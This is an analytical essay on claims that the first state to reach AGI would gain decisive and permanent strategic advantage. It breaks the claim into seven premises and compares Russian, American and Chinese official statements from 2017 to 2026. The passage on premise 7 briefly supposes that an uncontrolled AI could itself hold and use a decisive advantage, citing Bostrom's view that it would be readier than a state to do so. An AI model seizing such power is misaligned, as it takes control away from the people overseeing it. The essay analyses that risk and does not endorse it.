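# Claims that an AGI lead would confer decisive and permanent strategic advantage

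## What the claim says and the steps it needs

The claim is that the first state to build artificial general intelligence could use it to dominate every other state and keep that position for good. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put the claim very strongly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicting that AI far beyond the human level "will give a decisive military advantage".

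The claim matters to states even if it is false, because believing it changes what they do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, warn that an all-out race toward AGI poses serious security risks for the United States itself. They trace the race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". Their colleagues Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this incentive as a game in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI, and each country's payoff depends on whether it is the one that does. The more the benefit of coming first exceeds the perceived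 risks of hurrying, the more likely both are to hurry. Both can then end up hurrying even though they would be better off slowing down together, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

There is also a little evidence from people. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual processes. We can't tell from the exercises whether the belief led to the advice or whether more hawkish participants were more inclined to hold the belief.

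### The basic terms

Authors define AGI differently. Abraham and colleagues mean AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance, and for their game they also assume that AGI is a discontinuous change from existing AI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and they call the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable. If AGI arrives as a jump, there is a date on which one state has it and its rival does not. If capability instead climbs gradually past a threshold that nobody can locate, no identifiable event makes a state "first to AGI", and an analyst can only ask how far apart the two states are.

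Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied much of this debate's vocabulary, similarly defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field they care about. Some versions of the claim require only AGI running in very many copies, while others require superintelligence, and an argument that is sound for one may fail for the other.

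A lead is how many months or years the leader's best AI is ahead of the follower's. The leader and follower are states or blocs, nearly always the United States and China in current writing. The gap in capability depends on both the length of the lead and the pace of progress. If progress becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead amounts to five years of improvement at the old pace.

### Ahead, first, decisive, permanent

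Being ahead means only having the better AI at a given moment. A first-mover advantage is a benefit of having been first, and it may be small and may fade. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage as examples. In their game, the country that comes second gets a lower payoff than the first, but that payoff, B, is still above zero because the second country can adopt AGI once the first has developed it. Coming second in that model is therefore a smaller gain, far from subjection to the first country.

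The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. Mateusz, in work done at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes its definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from existing and future attacks. The advantage must also be over the rivals that actually exist, with whatever AI and weapons they have by then. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

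The holder of such an advantage could go on to form what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enforces itself once enough agents have adopted it. Bostrom (2017), in a paper on openness in AI development, separates the question of whether a singleton forms from the question of whether a small group captures the future, because many people's wills could shape what a singleton does. The national-security claim concerns one of several routes to a singleton, in which a single state forms it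 through its lead in AI.

An advantage is decisive if its holder could dominate now, but it is permanent only if nobody can later undo the result. Bostrom reasons that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies essential to its security. He adds that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. Both statements are about what could happen. A state might instead hold a decisive advantage for two years, decline to use it and lose it when the follower catches up. Or it might use the advantage and win, only for the resulting order to decay from within.

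A firm with the best chatbot is ahead and may have a first-mover advantage. The usual candidate for a decisive advantage that was not permanent is the United States' position as the sole nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* uses this example in its account of Bostrom's argument. One commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) doubted that the advantage was even decisive, since the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

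### The seven premises

To get from a lead in AI to lasting domination by the state that holds it, the argument draws on seven premises.

1. One state gets ahead in AI and stays ahead.
2. AI-driven research turns the lead into a large gap in capability.
3. The gap becomes overwhelming conventional and cyber power.
4. The gap also defeats nuclear retaliation.
5. Alternatively, the gap becomes overwhelming economic size.
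6. The holder uses its advantage and can keep it.
7. The holder controls its AI.

The main threat to premise 1 is diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals by copying, trade, hiring, publication or theft. If rivals can invest and imitate, early advantages tend to erode, and only the speed is uncertain.

Premise 2 rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. The leader's advantage depends on how fast this happens. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* contrasts a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to strong superintelligence within hours or weeks, with a slow one that takes months or years. In the fast case, the first project to take off would be far ahead of everyone else.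 In the slow case, several projects might be taking off at once, none with a massive lead. According to the essay, the slow case is likely if AI continues to be built on large language models. Premises 1 and 2 therefore trade off against each other. A lead of weeks might be enough if the explosion is very fast, while a state whose AI research speeds up only modestly would have to stay ahead for years.

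A large advantage may still be too small for premise 3. Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" does not let one state subjugate another, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger power failed to get the political result it wanted. These examples bear more on premise 6 than on premise 3, because American forces toppled the governments in Kabul and Baghdad within weeks but could not build a lasting order afterwards. A state would have to do both to dominate the world permanently.

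Premise 4 has to be separate because a follower may lose every conventional battle and still have a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of its own. An attacker could try to remove this capability with a counterforce strike, which is meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. It could also undermine deterrence in other ways, because deterrence works only if the follower's leaders are able and willing to order retaliation, their weapons can still be launched, and retaliation would do harm that the attacker cares about. By the reasoning in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an advantage that leaves all these conditions in place is not decisive, because the follower could deter its use just as it deters a nuclear first strike now.

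The economic route in premise 5 usually relies on explosive growth, meaning about 30 percent a year or more. An economy growing at 30 percent becomes nearly fourteen times as large in ten years, while one growing at 3 percent becomes about a third larger. An economy that large could buy weapons, allies and influence without any single breakthrough in arms. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses the term in its title for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

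Premise 6 combines willingness to use a decisive advantage with durability. Bostrom distinguishes having such an advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* builds willingness into the definition, on the ground that a means its owner would never use hardly counts as an advantage. Its example is a bioweapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity, which might tempt a terrorist group but is not an option for a democracy. Bostrom's distinction seems better for analysing states, because the reasons for restraint are themselves evidence. States rarely risk all their territory for the chance of a little more, as Dialogue Review summarises Bostrom's reasoning, and their leaders must worry about factions at home and the moral, political and financial consequences of an attack. Advanced AI might make some of these consequences less severe, for instance by making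 it possible to disarm a rival without killing anyone. Premise 6 has to establish lock-in, a state of affairs that its holders can maintain indefinitely, only if the claim is that the advantage is permanent as well as decisive.

Premise 7 concerns alignment (whether an AI system has the aims its developers intend) and control (whether they can direct, limit and stop it). Bostrom distinguishes the control problem, how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, how to get the people empowered by such AI to use it for the common good. Only the control problem has to be solved for the claim to be true, because a government that solved it could have a decisive advantage and use it terribly. If no one solves it, the AI itself holds whatever advantage follows from the other premises, and the state that built it may have no more say than its rivals over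 how that advantage is used. Bostrom also thinks that an AI would be more likely than a state to use such an advantage, because risk aversion and internal divisions would restrain it less.

### How the premises combine

Every version of the argument needs premises 1, 6 and 7, and either premise 5 or both 3 and 4. Premises 3 and 4 are needed together because conventional supremacy does not compel a follower that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nearly every version also needs premise 2, although RAND describes economic routes by which a lead widens without recursive self-improvement.

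The alternative is incomplete, because a follower with a tiny share of world output but a working nuclear arsenal could still refuse to take orders. Either the richer state eventually buys the means to defeat that arsenal, in which case the argument again needs premise 4, or the claim must be narrowed to dominance over nearly everything outside the follower's borders. That would be an enormous change in world politics, but it would fall short of complete world domination.

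Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true and that the premises are independent. The economic route needs five premises (1, 2, 5, 6 and 7), so the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The military route needs six, which gives about 26 percent. The chance that at least one route succeeds is about 38 percent. Under these assumptions, the conclusion is more likely false than true, even though each premise is likely to be true.

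The steps are probably not independent, because several of them depend on how powerful AI-driven research is. Very powerful research would widen the lead, speed up work on weapons and raise economic growth. Suppose the five-step route could play out in two equally likely worlds. In the first, AI-driven research is powerful and each step has a 95 percent chance; in the second, it is weak and each has a 65 percent chance. The average for each step is still 80 percent, but the chance that all five hold rises to about 44 percent, because the successes cluster in the first world. With perfect correlation it would be 80 percent. This is why the estimate for each step should assume that the earlier ones have come true, and why splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying casual guesses makes almost anything look improbable.

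The premises can also be negatively correlated. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which, as Bostrom notes, may make it less likely that anyone solves the control problem, so conditions that make premise 2 more likely may make premise 7 less likely. Mateusz observes that if China expected the United States to be about to gain a decisive advantage, it might strike first to prevent it. In that case, the plausibility of premises 3 and 4 would count against premise 1.

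### What AI could do and what a state is likely to get

Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from conflating two theses that Mateusz separates. The theoretical thesis is that AI able to give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle, however hard it would be to build. The practical thesis is that the United States can get such AI in the current technological, social and geopolitical situation, and soon enough to justify the major investment. One can accept the first thesis and doubt the second. Nobody knows what conditions recursive self-improvement requires or where its limits lie, and the longer the effort takes, the more chance affects who gets there first. Someone who doubts the practical thesis can still worry greatly about AI, since a system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to rearrange world politics reliably in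 one country's favour.

Policy analysts often take the arrival of AGI as a premise. In a report on the United States and China, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists, and makes no judgment about whether or when it will emerge (CNAS, 2026). That is a reasonable way to prepare for a contingency, but conclusions reached this way are not evidence of how likely the contingency is.

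A particular state's chance of gaining a decisive advantage also depends on how likely it is to be the one that succeeds. If there is a 33 percent chance that some state gains a decisive advantage, and a 60 percent chance that such a state would be the present leader, then the leader has about a 20 percent chance of gaining the advantage and about a 13 percent chance of living under another state's. Both numbers matter to a government deciding whether to race, and its decision may change them. Mateusz therefore treats the claim that racing is the best policy for the United States once rivals have responded as a separate thesis. It does not follow from the practical thesis, because an arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms even when one gains more power over the other.

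## What Russian, American and Chinese leaders and strategies have said since 2017

People who argue that an AI lead would be decisive often cite heads of state, above all Vladimir Putin, who said in 2017 that the leader in artificial intelligence would rule the world. The official record is more cautious than the lines people quote from it. American presidents have promised leadership and later dominance, and Chinese leaders have promised a world-leading industry. Almost none of these leaders has explained how being ahead in AI would let one state control the others.

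### Putin's remark of 1 September 2017

Putin was speaking to schoolchildren in Yaroslavl on the first day of the Russian school year. The Presidential Library's notice *Vladimir Putin will hold an open lesson in Yaroslavl* (2017) describes a careers forum where state enterprises, including the space agency Roscosmos and the nuclear company Rosatom, would advise gifted pupils on their future work. The organisers expected more than a million children to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). This English transcript covers Putin's opening remarks, in which he told the pupils that Russia needed technical progress to keep its sovereignty, and that he had competitors in mind rather than "enemies of every stripe". It does not include his remark about AI, which English readers know through news agencies' slightly differing translations.

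*Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes Putin from the Russian state-funded outlet RT. In RT's version, Putin called AI the future of all humankind, with "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Russian word for ruler, *vlastelin*, is grander than the English one and is also used for "lord" in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*.

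Most quotations stop there, but Putin went on to say that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", as quoted in SBS's *Putin* (2017). GantNews reported that he also said Russia would share its technology with the rest of the world if it became the leader, as it was already doing with nuclear technology. That comparison limits the promise, because Russia sells reactors and fuel abroad but not warheads. Still, he was arguing against any one country's monopoly on AI. Headlines typically kept only the remark about ruling the world, as in Fox News' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). Russia was well behind the United States and China in AI at the time and had an obvious interest in other countries sharing their technology.

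Putin's remark was about AI as a field of technology, and he did not mention human-level systems. He did not explain how leadership would turn into rule, how large a lead it would take, or how long the rule would last. SBS also reported a prediction from the same session that future wars will be fought by drones, and that a side whose drones have been destroyed will have to surrender. That prediction describes a way to win a war, but it is a separate claim about drones, and a state that loses a drone war may still have nuclear weapons.

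Putin's later statements developed the part of his remarks that headlines had left out. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he said that the West should not be allowed a monopoly in AI and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that a year later the authorities turned his recent statements about "sovereign AI" into another school lesson. These statements suggest that the Russian government is mostly worried about depending on someone else's AI.

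### American policy from 2019 to 2025

When reading the later official texts, it helps to check how much superiority the speaker claims (leadership, dominance, a decisive advantage or a permanent one), whether the claim is about AI or AGI, and whether the speaker explains how a lead would give a country power over other states.

Donald Trump's executive order of February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, described leadership in modest terms, as something the United States already had and should keep working for. It called continued American leadership "of paramount importance" to economic and national security and to shaping how AI develops worldwide. The order relied on research funding, access to government data, technical standards, training, and protection of American technology from rivals.

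The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, was more alarmed. Its final report of March 2021 warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The report came closer than any earlier American text to naming a military mechanism, arguing that AI would cut decision times from minutes to seconds and allow larger attacks, so a military without AI would be at a severe disadvantage against one that had it. That argument does not show that somewhat better AI would let one state dominate another that also has good AI, which is the situation between the United States and China. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, a concrete but limited margin.

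Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was the first presidential directive on national security to deal mainly with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI near the limit of current performance. Biden wrote that the United States must "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and that losing its technological edge would greatly harm national security. In his reasoning, too, rivals gain ground if American agencies are slow to adopt what American companies build. Biden also touched on recursive self-improvement by directing the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. His officials treated this as a hazard, and the memorandum contains no plan to use it to pull away from China.

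A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, issued the official American text closest to the full claim. It recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the defence secretary to give goods needed for AI the highest rating in the system that lets government orders go ahead of others. The commission's definition of AGI includes surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence in this report's terms.

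The recommendation refers to "AGI leadership" but doesn't explain what AGI would enable the United States to do to China. The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a decisive weapon without an argument for it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, came closer to giving a reason when he told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. By saying "often" and "shift", he claimed less than the analogy suggests. The Manhattan Project also gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted four years.

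Congress has not created such a programme. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, he also compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But its purpose differs from that of the commission's proposal, as it is an effort to use AI to speed up work in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing.

American policy language shifted from "leadership" to "dominance" in January 2025, when Trump's order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as purposes but does not explain how dominance would serve them. Trump's opening statement in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 (whose title begins *Winning the Race*), reproduced by Chiang, calls it a national security imperative "to achieve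 and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is the strongest phrase in any of the American strategies. But it describes technological dominance that a state has to maintain against competitors who are still racing, whereas Bostrom's singleton could prevent a challenge from arising.

The plan does explain how a lead would help a country. Its introduction says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem here means the chips, models, applications and developers that depend on one another. The country with the largest one gains much as a software company does when everyone builds on its platform. That advantage could be very valuable, so the plan tells agencies to promote exports of complete American AI packages to allies. But it is an ordinary first-mover advantage,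 which a rival can erode by selling cheaper products.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the more dramatic version of the claim in an August 2025 post. He wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had turned out wrong, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance. A few weeks earlier, the White House had announced a race for global dominance in a plan he co-signed, yet he was denying the step that would make winning that race decisive. The performance of models in August 2025 can't settle what later systems will do, but his post shows that the administration was not assuming a rapid take-off.

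### How AI became "Super Intelligence" in the autumn of 2026

Trump's own remarks in 2026 sound more absolute. In a July interview with CNBC, he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026), a news agency report, introduces this remark with the claim that the leading country would gain a "decisive global advantage", but those words are the reporter's. Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that when asked by reporters on 13 September whether AI needed stricter regulation or a slower pace, he said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports that he repeated the line at the United Nations General Assembly and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control AI".

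Trump made the strongest version of his claim on 29 September. At the White House he predicted a winner and a loser and added that "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Some foreign reports omit "probably", including Sputnik's Chinese-language *特朗普：美中兩國正在人工智能領域爭奪領導地位* (2026). If there is no second place, the runner-up gets nothing, unlike in the game by Abraham and colleagues. Trump did not explain why there would be no second place. MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) noted that he gave no date or terms for the contest.

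On the same day, Trump said "whoever wins super intelligence wins", but this was not a claim about superintelligence in the usual sense. That afternoon he signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including spam filters. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* rightly treats the phrase as the government's preferred name for advanced AI and not as a new technical category.

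The White House also applies the new name retroactively. Its fact sheet on the order, which 1news.az's *Белый дом* gives at length in Russian, describes the 2025 Action Plan as more than 90 measures to win the "Super Intelligence" race, although the plan's own title doesn't use that term. Anyone searching official American documents after September 2026 will therefore find many references to a race for superintelligence that concern AI in general. The order asked Trump's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. If that definition sets a threshold above today's systems, the term could acquire a technical meaning.

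The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also of 29 September, has little to do with beating China. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls on the capabilities and alignment of their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable.

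Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. His post, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, tasks the force with making sure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting the interests of Americans. The formal mandate therefore went back to "lead", the verb used in 2019. The force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. It will also look at how the government learns of hacks and other incidents involving AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "The risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, but he may have meant anything from lost markets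 to subjection.

American statements from November 2026 are more specific and less sweeping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking on 10 November before a trip to China, expected the two countries to keep competing while sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the "AI tech stack" and China's use of data, among other topics. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identifies AI, chips and data security as the report's main concerns.

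### Chinese policy from 2017 to 2026

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, about six weeks before Putin spoke. In the plan's opening, the government states that it wants to seize a major strategic opportunity and "build China's first-mover advantage" in AI (构筑我国人工智能发展的先发优势). The term 先发优势 is common in both business and strategy writing, and it means an advantage that comes from starting early, without implying how long that advantage lasts.

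Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications by 2025, and by 2030 reach a world-leading level overall and become a 世界主要人工智能创新中心. English versions often translate this last phrase as "the world's primary AI innovation center", but "a major world centre for AI innovation" is an equally good translation and a much less alarming goal. The word 主要 can mean "major" as well as "primary", and Chinese has no articles to show whether the phrase means one such centre or several.

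The State Council's plan described AI as the driving force of a new industrial transformation. It set a target for 2030 of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and more than 10 trillion yuan for related industries. It also called for military use of AI in command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, that AI has a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other technologies along behind it. He also called AI important for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology.

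By 2025 Chinese leaders were placing still more emphasis on using AI. Xi told the Politburo in April that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. In August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It called for new intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. A country could meet all of these targets with AI a year behind the American frontier.

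The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, has the same orientation. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the party's Central Committee called for China to 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点, "seize the commanding heights of the industrial application of AI". The full phrase is about using AI well in factories, hospitals and offices. "Commanding heights" is a military term, though, and an excerpt that stopped there would sound like a bid for supremacy.

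In its diplomacy, Beijing has argued against exclusive control of AI. Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's Action Plan, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese plan describes AI as a potential "international public good" and calls for cooperation on infrastructure, data, standards and safety, with help for developing countries. This position may be sincere, but a norm of access for everyone would also benefit China, which is behind in AI and faces American limits on chip sales. Putin had a similar incentive in 2017, since Russia was also behind.

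Beijing's account of its talks with Washington in September 2026 is similarly restrained. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations. Xi met Trump later that month, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Beijing's name was more accurate, because "Super Intelligence" means AI under Trump's order. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to hold talks and keep cooperating on the subject.

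### The statements compared

The table's permanence column shows, for each text, whether the speaker claimed that an advantage would last without continued effort to stay ahead.

| Text or statement | Superiority claimed | AI or AGI | Permanent? | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's development plan, July 2017 | First-mover advantage; world-leading level by 2030 | AI | No | Industrial growth; military applications |
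| Putin, September 2017 | Leader becomes "ruler of the world" | AI | Not stated | None |
| US executive order, February 2019 | Leadership | AI | No | Growth; influence over how AI develops |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Leadership | AI | No | Faster decisions and larger attacks |
| US national security memorandum, October 2024 | Leadership | AI, mainly frontier models | No | Faster adoption by security agencies |
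| U.S.-China Commission, November 2024 | "AGI leadership" | AGI | No | None in the recommendation |
| US executive order, January 2025 | "Global AI dominance" | AI | No, the US must "sustain" it | None |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Unchallenged" technological dominance | AI | No, the US must "maintain" it | Largest ecosystem sets standards and brings economic and military benefits |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | None | AI | No | None, since it seeks cooperation |
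| China's "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | None | AI | No | Adoption throughout the economy |
| Recommendations for China's five-year plan, October 2025 | "Commanding heights" of industrial application | AI | No | Adoption by industry |
| Trump, September 2026 | A winner, a loser and "probably" no second place | AI under a new name | Not stated | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | AI under a new name | No | None, since it concerns safeguards |
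| China on the dialogue with Washington, September 2026 | None | AI | No | None, since it concerns talks |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Leadership | AI under a new name | No | None |

Nobody in the table claims a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, and only the U.S.-China Commission proposes a national AGI programme. Putin and Trump made the two most sweeping statements, both in spoken remarks that did not explain how AI would produce the result. Governments that do describe a mechanism promise growth, influence over standards or a better military, which are relevant to the economic and conventional military steps of the argument. No government explains in these texts how an AI lead would overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

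Public documents are imperfect evidence of what governments believe. A government that expected to dominate the world through AI would have good reasons not to announce it, and it would keep its most sensitive assessments classified. So the table can't rule out that someone in Washington or Beijing accepts the claim, but it does show that anyone who says these governments have adopted it needs evidence other than their published strategies.

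### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

The commission's 2024 proposal rested partly on the belief that China was also in the race. Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and Aschenbrenner assumed in his essay that Beijing would make an all-out effort once it understood the stakes. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the commission's report contained no real evidence of a Chinese state effort to build AGI.

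There is some evidence that China takes AGI seriously. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能, the standard Chinese term for AGI, and to preventing its risks. A few weeks later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. But the term also means "general-purpose AI", and the city's measures dealt largely with computing power, data and large models of the kind that already existed. The Politburo's sentence can be read as a decision to pursue human-level AI or as a reaction to ChatGPT, which had appeared five months before.

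In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed to China's national political advisory body that the country give AGI the priority it had once given to "two bombs, one satellite", its nuclear and space programme under Mao. His proposal is a close Chinese counterpart to the Manhattan Project proposal, and came from an adviser of similar standing. In the private sector, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has described AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has talked about going on to superintelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, identifies prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that language models will lead to general AI and favour other routes, such as systems modelled on the brain or trained through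 robots. If these scientists are right, foreign observers who track only large language models could miss China's most important work.

The case that China is focused on adoption rests on what its central government funds, measures and rewards, and its most authoritative plans set targets for use. Schmidt, who had warned of China's ambitions as chair of the 2021 commission, wrote with Selina Xu in *The New York Times* in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI while China was putting existing AI to work. The U.S.-China Commission itself has since described much the same pattern. According to a hostile account on the Chinese site Guancha, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), the commission's August 2026 data report finds that China is pushing AI into many industries and collecting factory, business and physical data that no one could scrape from the internet.

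A congressional investigation of November 2026 found that China has another aim, which has little to do with reaching AGI first. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House Select Committee on China, concluded that Beijing deliberately spreads open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on them. The Select Committee titled its press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). If the finding is correct, China is competing for the largest ecosystem, the same prize that the American Action Plan described. A government that expected a decisive advantage from exclusive possession of the best AI would be unwise to let its companies give good models away. But this inference holds only for the models that China has released so far, because a follower can gain users by being open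 and then close its models once it catches up.

Computing power is a further constraint. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission's 2026 report found that American export controls had left a significant gap in the computing power available to China, and that the People's Liberation Army was seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI. The army's pursuit of the chips shows military interest in AI, which nobody disputes. The gap makes a crash programme harder to run at present, though it would also give Beijing a reason to hide one or to concentrate its chips in a few places.

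A state can pursue both adoption and AGI, which makes the dispute harder to settle. Wide use of AI brings in revenue, data and engineers that could later serve an attempt at AGI, and a state unsure whether AGI is near may sensibly invest in adoption while it waits. Public evidence supports the claims that leading Chinese companies want AGI, that some state-backed scientists want a national effort to build it, and that the national strategy gives priority to adoption. It does not show that Beijing has started its own Manhattan Project for AGI. There is therefore a real chance that, if Washington started one, Beijing would do so only in response.

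### Whether "dominance" is doctrine or slogan

The American term "dominance" is arguably a doctrine, because it has guided decisions. The January 2025 order required agencies to find existing rules and actions that conflicted with the policy of AI dominance and to suspend, revise or rescind them, so officials had to apply the term. The order also commissioned the Action Plan. The administration has used "dominance" or a synonym ever since.

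They applied it mostly to deregulation, construction and exports. Trump also promises "energy dominance", meaning producing and selling a great deal of energy, and the Action Plan's emphasis on ecosystems and exports fits that commercial sense. His conduct toward China also suggests a commercial aim. In December 2025 he said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which were far better than anything China could make in quantity, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Nine months later he agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents with Beijing, and within days he declared that there would probably be no second place. If he believed that the winner would permanently control the loser, he would be taking an extraordinary risk by selling China the chips. He may believe this and act inconsistently, or he may think the lead is too large for the sales to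 matter. The simpler explanation is that by "winning" he means having the biggest and most profitable AI industry.

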